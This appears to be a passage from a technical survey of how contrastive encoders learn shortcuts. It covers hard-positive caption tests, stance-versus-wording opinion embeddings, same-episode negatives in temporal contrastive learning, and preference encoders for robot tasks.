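Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, tested this by altering some captions so that they became false and others so that they stayed true. For a picture of brown grass, "blue grass" is a hard negative and "chestnut grass" is what they call a hard positive. CLIP rated the picture more similar to "blue grass" (0.240) than to "brown grass" (0.236). A model fine-tuned with hard negatives ranked "brown grass" (0.152) above "blue grass" (0.143), but it gave "chestnut grass" only 0.134, below the false caption.

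Their test contains 56,191 such cases. Some replace a word, and others swap two phrases. The usual score counts how often the original caption ranks above the false one. The stricter score requires both the original and the harmless rewording to rank above the false caption. The table gives both scores for replaced words, as percentages.

| Model | Original beats false caption | Both true captions beat it |
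|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6 | 46.8 |
| NegCLIP | 68.6 | 52.1 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 48.9 |
| Fine-tuned by Kamath and colleagues, hard negatives only | 73.9 | 55.7 |
| The same, with hard positives added | 69.0 | 58.0 |
| People | 97 | 97 |
| Guessing | 50 | 33.3 |

DAC-LLM, which was trained with false captions and captions written by a language model, beats CLIP by 26 points on the usual score but by only 2 on the stricter one. Some drop is expected, because guessing also scores lower on the stricter one. Most models trained with hard negatives still beat CLIP on the stricter score, so the training seems to teach them something about meaning, though much less than the usual score suggests.

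Kamath and colleagues attribute the new errors to how the training captions were made. Every altered caption in training was false, so a model can lower its loss by detecting alterations rather than changes in meaning. DAC-LLM's similarities fit this explanation, averaging 0.160 for original captions, 0.134 for false ones and 0.131 for harmless rewordings.

They then had a language model write a harmless rewording of each of the 591,753 training captions in MS-COCO, and trained with these as well as with false captions. This gave the best result in the table, though it was still far below human performance. A model trained only with harmless rewordings learned the opposite, that alterations never matter. The benefit also depended on the kind of alteration used in training. Training only on swapped phrases gave 51.6 per cent on the stricter test with replaced words, compared with 58.0 per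 cent for training on both kinds.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

Newer image-text encoders still make errors on detailed captions, according to *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built captions from annotated pictures, adding one object, attribute or relation at a time, and made false versions by replacing an item of one kind. The model had to pick the true caption from five. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy three recent encoders lost with each additional item of the tested kind, in captions that contained all three kinds.

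| Encoder | Per object | Per attribute | Per relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| PE-CLIP | 2.5 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.7 |

Adding items of other kinds often helped slightly. Another test compared each caption with short sentences that stated its parts separately. For captions with all three kinds of item, the recent encoders did only 2 to 5 points better with the separate sentences. For captions with just objects and attributes, the gain was about 12 points for SigLIP 2 and Qwen3 but only 1 for PE-CLIP. Combining the parts is therefore one source of error, but the encoders also recognise each kind of item less well when there are more items of that kind.

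This does not settle whether recent encoders still ignore word order, because every false caption swaps in something that the annotators did not record in the picture. An encoder that treated the caption as an unordered list could reject it if it recognised everything on the list. Gandhi and colleagues also tested only models that compare embeddings, and models that generate text may fail in other ways.

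### Opinions matched by their wording

Text encoders trained only on text can also match words instead of meaning. On online platforms for public deliberation, such as Polis and Remesh, people write opinions and vote on those of others. If embeddings placed opinions close together when the same people would endorse them, organisers could use the distances to form discussion groups or predict missing votes. But most text encoders learn to place texts on the same topic close together, so opposing opinions on a topic can end up near each other.

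In an example from *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026), the anchor statement is that something should be legal and that religion has "no place in politics" if people want to be free. A distractor repeats the anchor almost word for word but changes "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place". A third statement agrees with the anchor in different words, calling for secular legislation without religious influence. The encoder sentence-T5-XL gives the distractor a similarity of 0.87 to the anchor and the agreeing statement 0.82.

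To analyse such errors, Blair and colleagues split each embedding into two perpendicular parts. One carries stance and values, and the other carries everything else, such as style and wording, which they call nuisance. The similarity of two texts is then the sum of the similarities of their parts. With a for the anchor, p for the agreeing statement and n for the distractor, the margin is:

s(a,p) − s(a,n) = Δ_S + Δ_T

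Δ_S is the margin in the preference part and Δ_T is the margin in the nuisance part. In the example, the total margin is 0.82 − 0.87 = −0.05. We don't know how it splits between the two parts, but suppose the preference part contributes 0.15 to the similarity of the agreeing statement and 0.05 to that of the distractor. The nuisance part must then contribute 0.67 and 0.82, respectively. So Δ_S is 0.10 and Δ_T is −0.15, and the wording outweighs the stance even though the encoder represents both. If the nuisance part had less than two thirds of its current weight, the agreeing statement would rank first.

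In everyday data, people who agree tend to use similar words, which can hide the problem. On Polis and Remesh, participants' approval rate was 15 to 20 percentage points higher for the fifth of statements most similar to their own than for the least similar fifth. This difference could come from either part of the embedding.

Blair and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rewrite real participants' statements into 875 conflict triplets like the one above, in which wording is the context feature and stance is the target concept. The table shows how often (in per cent) four encoders ranked the agreeing statement above the distractor and, for comparison, how often they ranked statements in the same order as real participants did.

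| Encoder | Participants' own rankings | Conflict triplets |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2 | 48.3 |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4 | 26.7 |
| BGE-large | 59.2 | 6.3 |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8 | 8.2 |

They conclude that the success on real rankings comes almost entirely from wording and other nuisance features, but the results do not quite establish this. Real statements seldom repeat an opponent's sentence with two words changed, so the conflict triplets give wording an unusually large advantage. An encoder could fail on these triplets and still get some real rankings right because of stance.

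### Training on conflict triplets

Conflict triplets can also serve as training data. Blair and colleagues study scoring rules with the margin Δ_B + λΔ_T, where Δ_B is any fixed linear weighting of the preference part and λ is the weight of the nuisance part, Δ_T. Ordinary cosine similarity has λ = 1. The loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), falls as the margin in favour of the right answer grows. They prove that every λ from 0 up to but not including 1 gives a lower average loss than λ = 1 if the nuisance part meets two conditions. Whatever the preference parts are, it must on average favour the distractor or neither statement, and it must favour the distractor in at least some cases.

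The proof first shows that increasing λ from 0 raises the loss, because it adds a margin that points the wrong way on average. The loss is a convex function of λ, so its slope never decreases and the loss keeps rising until λ = 1. With the invented numbers above, the loss is 0.64 at λ = 0 and 0.72 at λ = 1.

By the same argument, the loss is lowest below λ = 0, where shared wording would count as evidence of disagreement. That would be a new shortcut, similar to detecting altered captions. Blair and colleagues recognise this danger and stop training early.

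They built a synthetic training set by collecting 2,000 political and social issues, having Claude Sonnet 4 write five opinions on each, and having GPT-4o turn each opinion into a conflict triplet. Training sentence-T5-XL on 750 triplets for 46 steps raised its accuracy on the test triplets from 48.3 to 80.0 per cent, and e5-large-v2 rose to 78.7. BGE-large and all-mpnet-base reached only 32.8 and 27.4, so they still usually scored the distractor above the agreeing statement. On the printed example, the trained sentence-T5-XL ranks the agreeing statement only narrowly above the distractor, at 0.81 to 0.79.

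The gains on real rankings were much smaller. These rankings came from 1,462 participants in 11 surveys and online discussions on topics such as abortion, Brexit and campus protests. Average accuracy rose from 65.2 to 68.6 per cent for sentence-T5-XL and by 0.8 to 2.6 points for the other three encoders. The trained sentence-T5-XL had the highest average of all encoders compared, including 25 without this training. Its accuracy improved on 8 of the 11 datasets and fell on three, with the largest drop on universal basic income, from 69.2 to 61.9 per cent. Weighting every participant equally turns those three losses into small gains and gives an average gain of 2.0 points over all datasets. Predictions improved for 52 per cent of participants and got worse for 31 per cent.

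Blair and colleagues varied the wording of the positive and the negative separately to find out which part of a triplet matters. The table shows the percentage accuracy of sentence-T5-XL after each kind of training.

| Wording of positive | Wording of negative | Participants' own rankings | Conflict triplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different from anchor | Similar to anchor | 68.5 | 79.9 |
| Similar | Similar | 66.8 | 78.9 |
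| Different | Different | 66.0 | 74.1 |
| Similar | Different | 64.3 | 71.1 |
| No training | | 65.2 | 48.3 |

The full conflict triplets, in the first row, work best. But accuracy on conflict triplets also rises from 48.3 to 71.1 per cent in the fourth row, where the wording always favours the right answer, the opposite of the theorem's condition. The theorem cannot explain this gain because it holds the weighting of the preference part fixed, and training on opposed opinions probably strengthens that part. With settings chosen for a similar set of triplets, accuracy was 67.0 per cent on participants' own rankings and 59.3 per cent on conflict triplets, so the size of the effect depends heavily on how the encoder is trained.

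Other choices mattered less. Replacing the loss with InfoNCE gave almost the same accuracy on real rankings. Triplets written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4o-mini worked about as well as GPT-4o's, so the encoder was not simply learning patterns specific to one model's text. Swapping the positive and negative in 10 per cent of the training triplets lowered accuracy on conflict triplets by 3 points but barely changed accuracy on real rankings.

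### A projection learned from votes

Where participants have already voted on a topic, a simpler method works better. Blair and colleagues leave sentence-T5-XL unchanged and multiply its embeddings by a matrix that reduces each one to 20 numbers. They choose the matrix so that statements a participant prefers end up closer to that participant's own. This method ranks 77.6 per cent of real pairs correctly, compared with 68.6 per cent for the trained encoder, and needs about 50 labelled triplets to outperform it. But each topic needs its own votes and its own matrix.

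The same projection gets 81.1 per cent of the conflict triplets right, although it was not trained on any. In the printed example, the agreeing statement has a similarity of 0.99 to the anchor, and the distractor has a similarity of −0.74. The unchanged encoder must therefore already represent stance in a form that a linear map can extract. As in the two-number embedding of room and action, the information is present but has too little influence on distances.

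Learning the projection from votes does not completely remove the influence of wording, because agreement and wording are correlated in its training data. When Blair and colleagues fitted the projection to the encoder trained on conflict triplets, accuracy on real rankings rose only from 77.6 to 78.0 per cent, but accuracy on conflict triplets rose from 81.1 to 87.4 per cent. They suggest that the first projection kept some directions that reflect wording because they help predict votes in ordinary data. A test on more votes from the same discussions would have shown almost none of this improvement.

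## Why do encoders trained on sequences recognise the episode rather than progress within it?

Temporal contrastive learning trains an encoder on trajectories, the sequences of states or images recorded in single episodes. It treats moments close together in one trajectory as positives. Engineers often want the distances between the resulting representations to measure progress, so that a robot or program can choose the action that brings it closest to its goal. But negatives usually come from other trajectories, and the encoder can then identify the positive from anything that stays constant within an episode. In a video recording, this includes the room, the camera, the lighting and usually the objects.

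In the usual recipe, the anchor is a random state from a trajectory, and the positive is a state some random number of steps later, with short gaps the most likely. For example, if each further step has a 90 per cent chance of being added, the average gap is 10 steps. The other anchors' positives serve as negatives, and the loss is InfoNCE. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) still chooses positives this way and samples its negatives independently of the anchor.

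### Encoders that recognise the maze

Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning*, tested this method on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a maze. They used 12-by-12 boards with four boxes, and 100,000 trajectories that solved the puzzle, though not by the shortest route. The walls differ from one trajectory to the next. The encoder picked out the positives with nearly 100 per cent accuracy almost from the start of training. In a two-dimensional map of its embeddings, each maze formed its own tight cluster.

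Such an encoder is of little use for solving the puzzle. A program choosing its next move compares the possible next states with the goal, and all of these have the same walls. If the embedding encodes only the walls, every move looks equally good.

To measure this, Ziarko and colleagues computed the distance from each state's embedding to that of the last state in its trajectory. They then compared how these distances ranked with how the numbers of remaining steps ranked. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated. For the standard encoder in Sokoban, the correlation was low despite the near-perfect accuracy. The same thing happened in Digit Jumper, where the player crosses a grid of numbers and each number gives the length of the next jump. The grid stays the same throughout an episode, and the standard encoder gave all the states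 of an episode nearly the same embedding.

The rank correlation seems to be a reasonable guide to usefulness in these puzzles. Ziarko and colleagues did 96 short training runs on each of three puzzles (two sizes of Sokoban and the Rubik's Cube), varying the network size and the distance measure. Across these runs, a higher rank correlation tended to go with a larger share of puzzles solved (correlations of 0.80 to 0.90). However, the number of steps in a recording can exceed the true distance to the goal, because the player may have taken a detour. *Directed Temporal Representations for Offline Visual Control* (2026) therefore treats recorded time only as a reference. Its encoder's distances had a rank correlation with recorded time of 0.80 in a navigation task but only 0.22 in a cube-moving task. The paper distinguishes this overall agreement from the local structure that helps in choosing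 an action.

### Subtracting the context

Ziarko and colleagues explain the failure by splitting each state into two parts, s = (c, f), where the context c stays constant throughout a trajectory and f changes. In Sokoban, c is the layout of walls and marked squares, and f is the positions of the player and the boxes.

Their remedy, in its ideal form, takes every negative from the anchor's own context, so that the encoder cannot use the maze to identify the positive. With ordinary negatives, InfoNCE gives a lower bound on the mutual information I(X; X⁺) between the anchor X and the positive X⁺. Drawing the negatives from the anchor's context changes this to a lower bound on I(X; X⁺ | C), which is how much the anchor reveals about the positive when the context C is already known.

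The two quantities are related by the chain rule for mutual information, which allows us to split what X and C together reveal about X⁺ in two ways:

I(X⁺; X, C) = I(X⁺; C) + I(X⁺; X | C)

I(X⁺; X, C) = I(X⁺; X) + I(X⁺; C | X)

The right-hand sides must be equal, so:

I(X; X⁺ | C) = I(X; X⁺) − I(X⁺; C) + I(X⁺; C | X)

Ziarko and colleagues assume that a later state is conditionally independent of the context given an earlier state. In other words, once we know the earlier state, learning the context tells us nothing more about the later one. This holds in Sokoban because every state shows the whole maze. The last term is then zero, which leaves:

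I(X; X⁺ | C) = I(X; X⁺) − I(X⁺; C)

Suppose there are 1,024 equally common mazes, so the maze provides 10 bits of context, and the anchor also reveals 3 bits about where the player and boxes are in the positive. All 13 bits are useful with ordinary negatives, but only the 3 bits about the player and boxes are useful with context-matched negatives. With 511 ordinary negatives, the maze alone could nearly saturate the loss.

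Ziarko and colleagues compare the subtracted term to adversarial training, which penalises an encoder for keeping certain information. The comparison is loose because in Sokoban every state reveals its maze, so the subtracted term is 10 bits whatever the encoder does. The formula doesn't show whether context-matched negatives remove the context from the representation or only stop rewarding the encoder for keeping it.

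### Two pairs from each trajectory

The ideal method requires someone to decide what the context is. A program cannot determine from its first view of a Sokoban board that boxes move and walls do not. The practical method, called CRTR after the paper's title, instead uses the trajectory as a proxy for the context. It puts each trajectory into the batch several times and draws a new anchor and positive each time. The loss is still InfoNCE over the whole batch, but some negatives now come from the anchor's own trajectory, usually from a moment farther from the anchor than the positive is.

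The repetition factor is the number of times each trajectory appears in a batch, and Ziarko and colleagues recommend 2. In a batch of 512 pairs, each anchor then has 511 negatives, only one of which comes from its own trajectory. An idealised encoder that represents only the maze has no loss when every pair comes from a different maze. With a repetition factor of 2, it cannot tell the positive from the one negative in the same maze, so its loss is log 2, or 0.69 nats. To lower this loss, the encoder has to represent something that changes during the episode.

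But with the practical method, the encoder can still lower its loss by recognising the maze. Guessing among 512 options gives a loss of 6.24 nats, and recognising the maze removes 5.55 of them. Performance got worse when Ziarko and colleagues took all negatives from the anchor's trajectory, which is closer to the ideal method. Repetition factors above 2 lowered performance slightly in Sokoban and often much more in other puzzles.

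How the extra negatives enter the batch also matters. Ziarko and colleagues tried keeping one pair per trajectory and adding a single state from the same trajectory as a further negative. Neither a random state, the first state nor the last state worked well. They argue that training pushes such a state away from the anchor and nothing pulls it back, so its embedding can drift arbitrarily far. In CRTR, every negative is also the positive of another anchor, which prevents this drift. Rescaling the extra negatives' contribution to the loss made this alternative as good as CRTR on cubes scrambled with 10 moves, but not with 15 or 20, and in Sokoban only CRTR helped.

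### Five puzzles

Ziarko and colleagues compared CRTR with standard contrastive training, with a supervised network that predicts the number of steps between two states, and with DeepCubeA, an earlier method that learns to estimate the distance to the goal. Besides Sokoban, Digit Jumper and the Rubik's Cube, they used the 15-Puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a frame, and Lights Out, in which pressing a light also switches its neighbours. All the methods guided the same best-first search, which always continues from whichever of the positions found so far seems closest to the goal.

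CRTR solved the most puzzles in two of the five domains and was among the best methods in the other three. Its largest gains over standard contrastive training came in Sokoban and Digit Jumper, the two domains with a constant context.

Ziarko and colleagues also tested the encoders without search. The program compares every state it can reach in one move, goes to the one whose embedding is closest to the goal's, and never returns to a visited state. It still needs the puzzle's rules to compute the result of each move. CRTR solved nearly all the puzzles this way in every domain except Sokoban. The table gives the numerical results they report for the Rubik's Cube and the 15-Puzzle. The search could create up to 6,000 positions.

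| | CRTR | Standard contrastive | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes solved with search (per cent) | 63 | 54 | 0 |
| Average moves per solved cube, with search | 57 | 63 | none solved |
| Average moves per solved cube, without search | 449 | 1,830 | none solved |
| Average moves per solved 15-Puzzle, without search | 82 | 120 | 1,054 |

CRTR solved every cube within 6,000 moves without search, but solved fewer with it. Perhaps the search used much of its budget returning to earlier positions that looked promising, whereas the simple rule always moves on. The solutions found without search are very long, though. Beginners' methods take about 100 moves, and an optimal solution never needs more than 26. On the way, CRTR assembles small blocks of matching pieces, as people do, although it was trained only on random sequences of 21 moves.

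Few Sokoban puzzles were solved without search. Ziarko and colleagues attribute this to dead ends. A box pushed into a corner can never come out, and a program that commits to each move cannot undo the mistake. Removing a shortcut does not help, because the distances can rank most states correctly and still be wrong about the move that makes the puzzle unsolvable.

### When nothing stays constant

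The Rubik's Cube has no fixed walls, and any position can be reached from any other, but CRTR helps there too, although less than in Sokoban. It probably helps because a single turn moves only 20 of the 54 stickers, so states a few moves apart look alike, while states from different trajectories have little in common. Ziarko and colleagues found that, in the well-scrambled part of the trajectories, simple rules such as counting differing stickers could tell positive from negative pairs with 90 per cent accuracy. The unchanged stickers act as a temporary context that helps to match states but indicates very little about how many moves remain to the solution. A negative from the same trajectory may share some of these stickers, which makes them a less reliable cue.

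The same may apply to robots. In an appendix, Ziarko and colleagues trained encoders on Adroit, a set of trajectories of a simulated robotic hand performing tasks that need fine motor control. The rank correlation between distance and time was above 0.9 with CRTR, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 with standard training, depending on the task. With standard training, the correlation also fluctuated and sometimes fell as training went on. They call the improvement a little surprising and suggest that the hand's starting position, which differs between trajectories, acts as a slowly changing context. They did not test this explanation, for instance by starting every trajectory from the same position, and they did not use the embeddings to control the hand.

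### Negatives from the same video in 2017

In *Time-Contrastive Networks*, Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017) had already taken all their negatives from the anchor's own episode. They used two smartphones to film people pouring liquids. The person pouring held one phone, and the other moved freely around the scene. The anchor and the positive are frames from the two phones at the same instant, and the negative is a frame from another moment of the same video. Training used a triplet loss with a margin of 0.2.

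The room, the lighting and the colour of the cup are the same in all three frames, so the encoder cannot use them as shortcuts. Viewpoint doesn't help either, because the positive comes from the other phone. If the negative comes from the anchor's phone, the triplet is a conflict triplet, and an encoder that relies on viewpoint will get it wrong.

Sermanet and colleagues started with a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on 133 videos of about five seconds each. They also trained a version that used one camera at a time, in which the positive is a frame within 0.2 seconds of the anchor and the negatives are frames further away in the same video. To test the encoders, they matched each frame of one video to the frame with the nearest embedding in another video. The alignment error measures how far the matched frame is from the corresponding stage of pouring, as a share of the video's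 length. The attribute error measures how often the two frames differ in properties such as the tilt of the container or whether liquid is flowing.

| Encoder | Alignment error (per cent) | Attribute error (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of frame | 28.1 | 54.2 |
| ImageNet network | 29.8 | 51.9 |
| One camera | 25.8 | 24.3 |
| Two cameras | 18.8 | 21.4 |

The ImageNet network did no better than chance at finding the same stage of pouring in another video. The single-camera version was only slightly better, although the background could not serve as a shortcut in its training. It may have learned to tell moments apart by details that matter only within one video, such as the hand's exact position in the frame. Such details are less useful when the positive comes from another angle.

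The difference also mattered for control. Sermanet and colleagues trained a robot arm to pour beads, rewarding it for keeping its camera images close to a person's demonstration in the embedding space. The arm poured reliably after ten rounds of ten attempts with the two-camera encoder, but failed with the other encoders.

These experiments show that the second camera helps, but not whether taking negatives from the same video helps, because Sermanet and colleagues never trained their network with negatives from other videos.

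### Clocks, shadows and moving diamonds

Using negatives from the same episode only prevents shortcuts based on features that stay the same throughout it. Suppose there is a clock on the wall behind the person pouring. Frames taken by the two phones at the same instant show the same clock time, and every negative shows a different one. An encoder can identify the positive using the clock and ignore the cup. A shadow barely moves in five seconds, but it could provide the same shortcut in a recording of several hours.

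The rank correlation would not reveal this shortcut. The clock's distance from its final reading shrinks with every step, so an encoder that encodes only the clock would score a perfect 1. A Sokoban board contains no clock, but many things in robot recordings may change steadily with time. A better test would use recordings in which the robot pauses or undoes part of its work, because time goes on while progress stops or reverses.

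Gulati and Nemenman measured how the speed at which a nuisance changes affects training. They used the moving-dot task from *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022), in which a dot wanders around a square for 17 frames against a noisy background. The encoder trains alongside a second network that predicts the next embedding from the current one and the dot's movement. In the 2022 experiments, a linear probe could locate the dot when the noise changed in every frame. The probe failed when the noise stayed fixed within each episode and differed between episodes, even after training on a million sequences. An encoder that copies only the fixed noise minimises InfoNCE, by the same alignment and uniformity argument that Robinson and colleagues used.

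Gulati and Nemenman reproduced this failure with negatives from other episodes. When they instead took all the negatives from the anchor's own episode, the probe located the dot about as well as a network trained with labels, even when the fixed noise was strong. They found the same for the angle of a swinging pendulum in real video with added noise.

They then let the noise drift at different speeds. With negatives from other episodes, the probe's error rose steadily as the noise slowed, until it was close to chance level. With negatives from the same episode, the error was low for very fast and very slow noise and peaked when the noise changed over about the length of an episode. Noise at this speed is similar enough in neighbouring frames to identify the positive, and different enough in distant frames to rule out the negatives. A moving shadow behaves similarly. The peak in error shrank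 as episodes became longer but never disappeared.

Taking every negative from the same episode worked for the dot and the pendulum but made CRTR worse at puzzles. Gulati and Nemenman note that an episode has to cover a representative part of what the system can do. A dot can wander over much of its square in one episode, but a trajectory of 21 random turns covers practically none of the positions of a Rubik's Cube, so comparisons with other trajectories may be the only way to learn how distant positions relate. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly. Repeating motion causes a different problem, because a pendulum that completes a full swing returns to an earlier position, and training then pushes apart two frames that show the same state.

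A nuisance that moves predictably is harder to exclude from an embedding than one that drifts randomly. In *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning*, Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024) placed ten coloured diamonds over the images of simple video games. The diamonds started in random places and followed fixed paths. The researchers trained an encoder to distinguish pairs of frames from one video from pairs of frames from different videos, then trained a player that saw only the embeddings. The player learned well without the diamonds but failed completely with them. Images reconstructed from the embeddings showed the diamonds but not the parts of the scene that mattered for the game. An encoder trained to predict future frames worked better, although its performance also fell.

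The negatives in this experiment came from other videos, so the encoder could have picked out the positive by the colours of the diamonds. With negatives from the same video, the colours would not help, but the encoder could still use the diamonds' positions to judge how far apart in time two frames are.

Misra and colleagues also proved that video alone is sometimes not enough. For example, a screen might show many identical mazes, each with its own moving figure, when the player controls only one of them. The video doesn't show which one, so an encoder must track them all, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of mazes. No choice of negatives can solve this, because the video doesn't show which changes the player causes. A record of the player's actions would supply that information.

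Training without negatives does not avoid these shortcuts. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder to predict its own later embeddings on DROID, a collection of real robot videos whose scene changes with every episode. In the runs they followed for more than 50 epochs, which combined a prediction loss with a term that spreads the embeddings out, only about 1 per cent of the variation in the embeddings lay within episodes. The embeddings represented the scene but not the robot's arm. In their analysis, a clock or fan that moves predictably is equivalent to a fixed background, because the encoder can predict both perfectly.

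A clock no longer helps the encoder if the positive comes from another recording at the same stage of the task. In *Visual Task Progress Estimation with Appearance Invariant Embeddings*, Maeda, Väätäinen and Yoshida (2020) adapted time-contrastive networks to use such positives. They simulated two tasks, a robot clearing objects from a floor and the filling of a cup, and divided each run into 16 stages. Frames from the same stage were positives even if the colours, objects and viewpoints differed, and frames from other stages were negatives. In 50 test runs of each task, the distance to the goal image fell almost steadily as the task progressed. When the robot used the embeddings to decide when to stop, the number of objects left on the floor was close to the target on average, but it varied more when the target was between 10 and 13 objects.

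Maeda and colleagues did not compare this with other ways of choosing pairs, so it is unclear how much of the result is due to matching stages. The method also requires a stage label for every frame. These labels are easy to get in a simulation that removes one object at a time, but real recordings rarely have them. Dividing each recording into 16 equal parts would not be a safe substitute, because if every recording started at nine o'clock and ran at the same pace, the encoder could again use the clock to identify the positive.

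## How do starting positions and scenes mislead encoders of robot tasks?

Engineers also train encoders to represent which task a robot performed, or what a person cares about in how it did so. The shortcuts then come from whatever tends to accompany the task in the recordings, such as the arm's starting position, the room or the objects on the table.

Suppose a robot carries cups to a table, and its owner wants it to keep them upright. To teach an encoder this preference, engineers show the owner three recorded motions and ask which two are most alike. The owner picks the two in which the cup stays upright. Both happen to start from the left shelf, while the third, in which the cup tilts, starts from the right shelf.

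An encoder could output 0 for every motion that starts on the left and 1 for every motion that starts on the right. The table gives this encoder's triplet loss for this query and two others, using squared distances and a margin of 0.2. Either of the two upright motions can be the anchor.

| Starts of the two upright motions | Start of the tilted motion | Loss, first upright motion as anchor | Loss, second upright motion as anchor |
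|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | Right | 0 | 0 |
| Left, left | Left | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Left, right | Left | 1.2 | 0.2 |

If every query is like the one in the first row, the encoder satisfies every triplet without representing the cup. The starting shelf is then a shortcut, as wording was for the encoders of opinions. The query in the last row exposes this shortcut because it is a conflict triplet when the left-hand upright motion is the anchor.

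Such queries occur without being designed if the starting shelf is random, because half of all queries with one odd motion out then have a matching pair from different shelves. An encoder that separates motions only by starting shelf then has an average loss no lower than that of an encoder with a constant output, however far apart it places the two shelves. But random starts may not be enough if the cup stays upright in all three motions, because the owner still has to pick two and might well pick the two that start from the same shelf.

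### Asking people which motions are alike

Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, trained encoders on queries of this kind. They asked people to pick the two most similar trajectories out of three because people are better at comparing similarities than at rating them. They apply the triplet loss twice, using each chosen trajectory once as the anchor. A second network then takes the embeddings as input and learns one person's preferences from pairwise comparisons of trajectories. The same encoder can in principle serve many people, since someone who wants a mug kept far from the laptop and someone who wants it close both care about that distance.

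The first experiments used simulated people as judges. In the more realistic of two simulations, an arm with seven joints moved over a table, with a laptop and a person nearby. The simulated judge compared trajectories by four features: height above the table, whether the hand was upright, and the distances to the laptop and the person. With 1,000 queries, a linear readout recovered these features better from the new encoder than from a variational autoencoder or from encoders trained on preferences. With 100 queries, the new encoder was no more useful for learning preferences than an untrained one. Encoders trained on preferences were often worse than untrained ones, perhaps because they had learned features that merely correlated with the preferences in the training data.

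Ten volunteers then each answered 100 similarity queries in a version with only two features: height above the table and distance from the laptop. The encoder trained on their answers was about twice as good as an untrained one at predicting these features. It also helped predict the preferences of people whose answers it was not trained on.

Bobu and colleagues varied the starting positions by building the arm's trajectories from 10,000 random pairs of start and goal. This probably produced many conflict triplets, so the design works against the shortcut, but the team never measured whether an encoder would rely on the starting position. They could have trained a second encoder on queries in which the starting position correlated with one of the features, then tested both encoders on queries that broke this correlation.

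Randomizing the starting position also doesn't guarantee that people ignore it. The volunteers saw the path of each motion drawn on a screen, which made the start easy to notice. Some had trouble weighing the two features against each other, and some judged similarity differently depending on the viewpoint. A person who is unsure might go by the shape of the path, and the starting position would then influence the labels.

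*What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used videos and a different kind of query. A simulated person ranks three videos by preference. The best becomes the anchor, the second-best the positive and the worst the negative. The method measures the distance between two videos by matching their frames so that the total distance between matched frames is as small as possible. The robot then learns by trial and error, earning a higher reward the more closely its own video matches a preferred one.

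In one simulated task, the person wanted a robot arm to push two objects to a goal together rather than one at a time. After training on 150 ranked triplets, the robot succeeded about 70 per cent of the time, roughly as often as with the true reward. The alternatives rarely succeeded more than 10 per cent of the time. In a harder version with extra objects in several colours, where shape mattered but colour did not, the robot still succeeded about 65 per cent of the time.

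Tian and colleagues also mapped which parts of the image contributed most to the embeddings. A network trained to predict the reward directly from the same number of queries responded strongly to the robot arm and the background, while their own network responded to the objects and the goal. These maps are indirect evidence, for the same reasons as the saliency maps of heart scans. A stronger test would make colour predict the preference during training and reverse that relationship afterwards. Tian and colleagues varied the colours and, in another test, the type of robot, but did not test whether the starting position acted as a shortcut.

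### Adding a reason

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, ran a reversal test of this kind. In their simulation, a robot should always handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in picking and pulling tasks and always blue in pushing and placing tasks. The model learned from pairs of trajectories, one with each cube, and had to score the one with the larger cube higher. The researchers then swapped the colours.

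A model trained only on images of the pulling task was right about every pair with the familiar colours but only 5.3 per cent of pairs with swapped colours, so it was evidently judging by colour.

Their remedy attaches a reason to each preference, in this case that the cube is larger. A language model turns the reason into a vector ψ and the description of the task into a vector θ. The score of a trajectory with embedding φ is φ·θ. The method splits the embedding into a part along the reason and a remainder:

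φ = φ∥ + φ⊥, where φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

The score splits in the same way, into φ∥·θ and φ⊥·θ. Training requires the first part to explain the preference. The stricter of two variants also penalises any difference in φ⊥·θ between the two trajectories. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of image-trained models when the colours are swapped.

| Training | Pick up | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
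| One task, no reasons | 16.7 | 61.0 | 46.0 | 5.3 |
| Four tasks, no reasons | 53.3 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 58.7 |
| Four tasks, with reasons (stricter variant) | 96.0 | 100 | 100 | 98.0 |

The gains were smaller when the models received a numerical description of the scene instead of images, and accuracy on pulling fell from 90.7 to 86.0 per cent.

The formula alone doesn't separate size from colour. Within one task, every pair comes with the same reason, so ψ is a single fixed direction, and an encoder could represent the cube's colour along it with just as low a loss as if it represented size. Size has an advantage only because the tasks link it to opposite colours and share one direction for the reason. An encoder that relied on colour would have to recognise the task first and then look for red or blue accordingly. Training on four tasks without reasons already helps in a similar way.

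Likewise, adding "because the cup stays upright" to each answer would not help if every upright motion started from the left shelf. It might help if the robot also learned a second task in which the upright motions started from the right. Hwang and colleagues used a program to generate the preferences and reasons, so it is unclear how well the method works with reasons given by people.

### Videos grouped by their objects

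A person can also tell a robot what to do by showing it a video. *BC-Z* (Jang, Irpan and colleagues, 2022) trained a robot to imitate demonstrations of 100 tasks, instructed by either a written command or a video of a person doing the task. The tasks used two separate sets of objects, one for 21 tasks and the other for 79. When the researchers trained the video encoder with a contrastive loss alongside the imitation loss, its embeddings fell into two main clusters, one for each set of objects.

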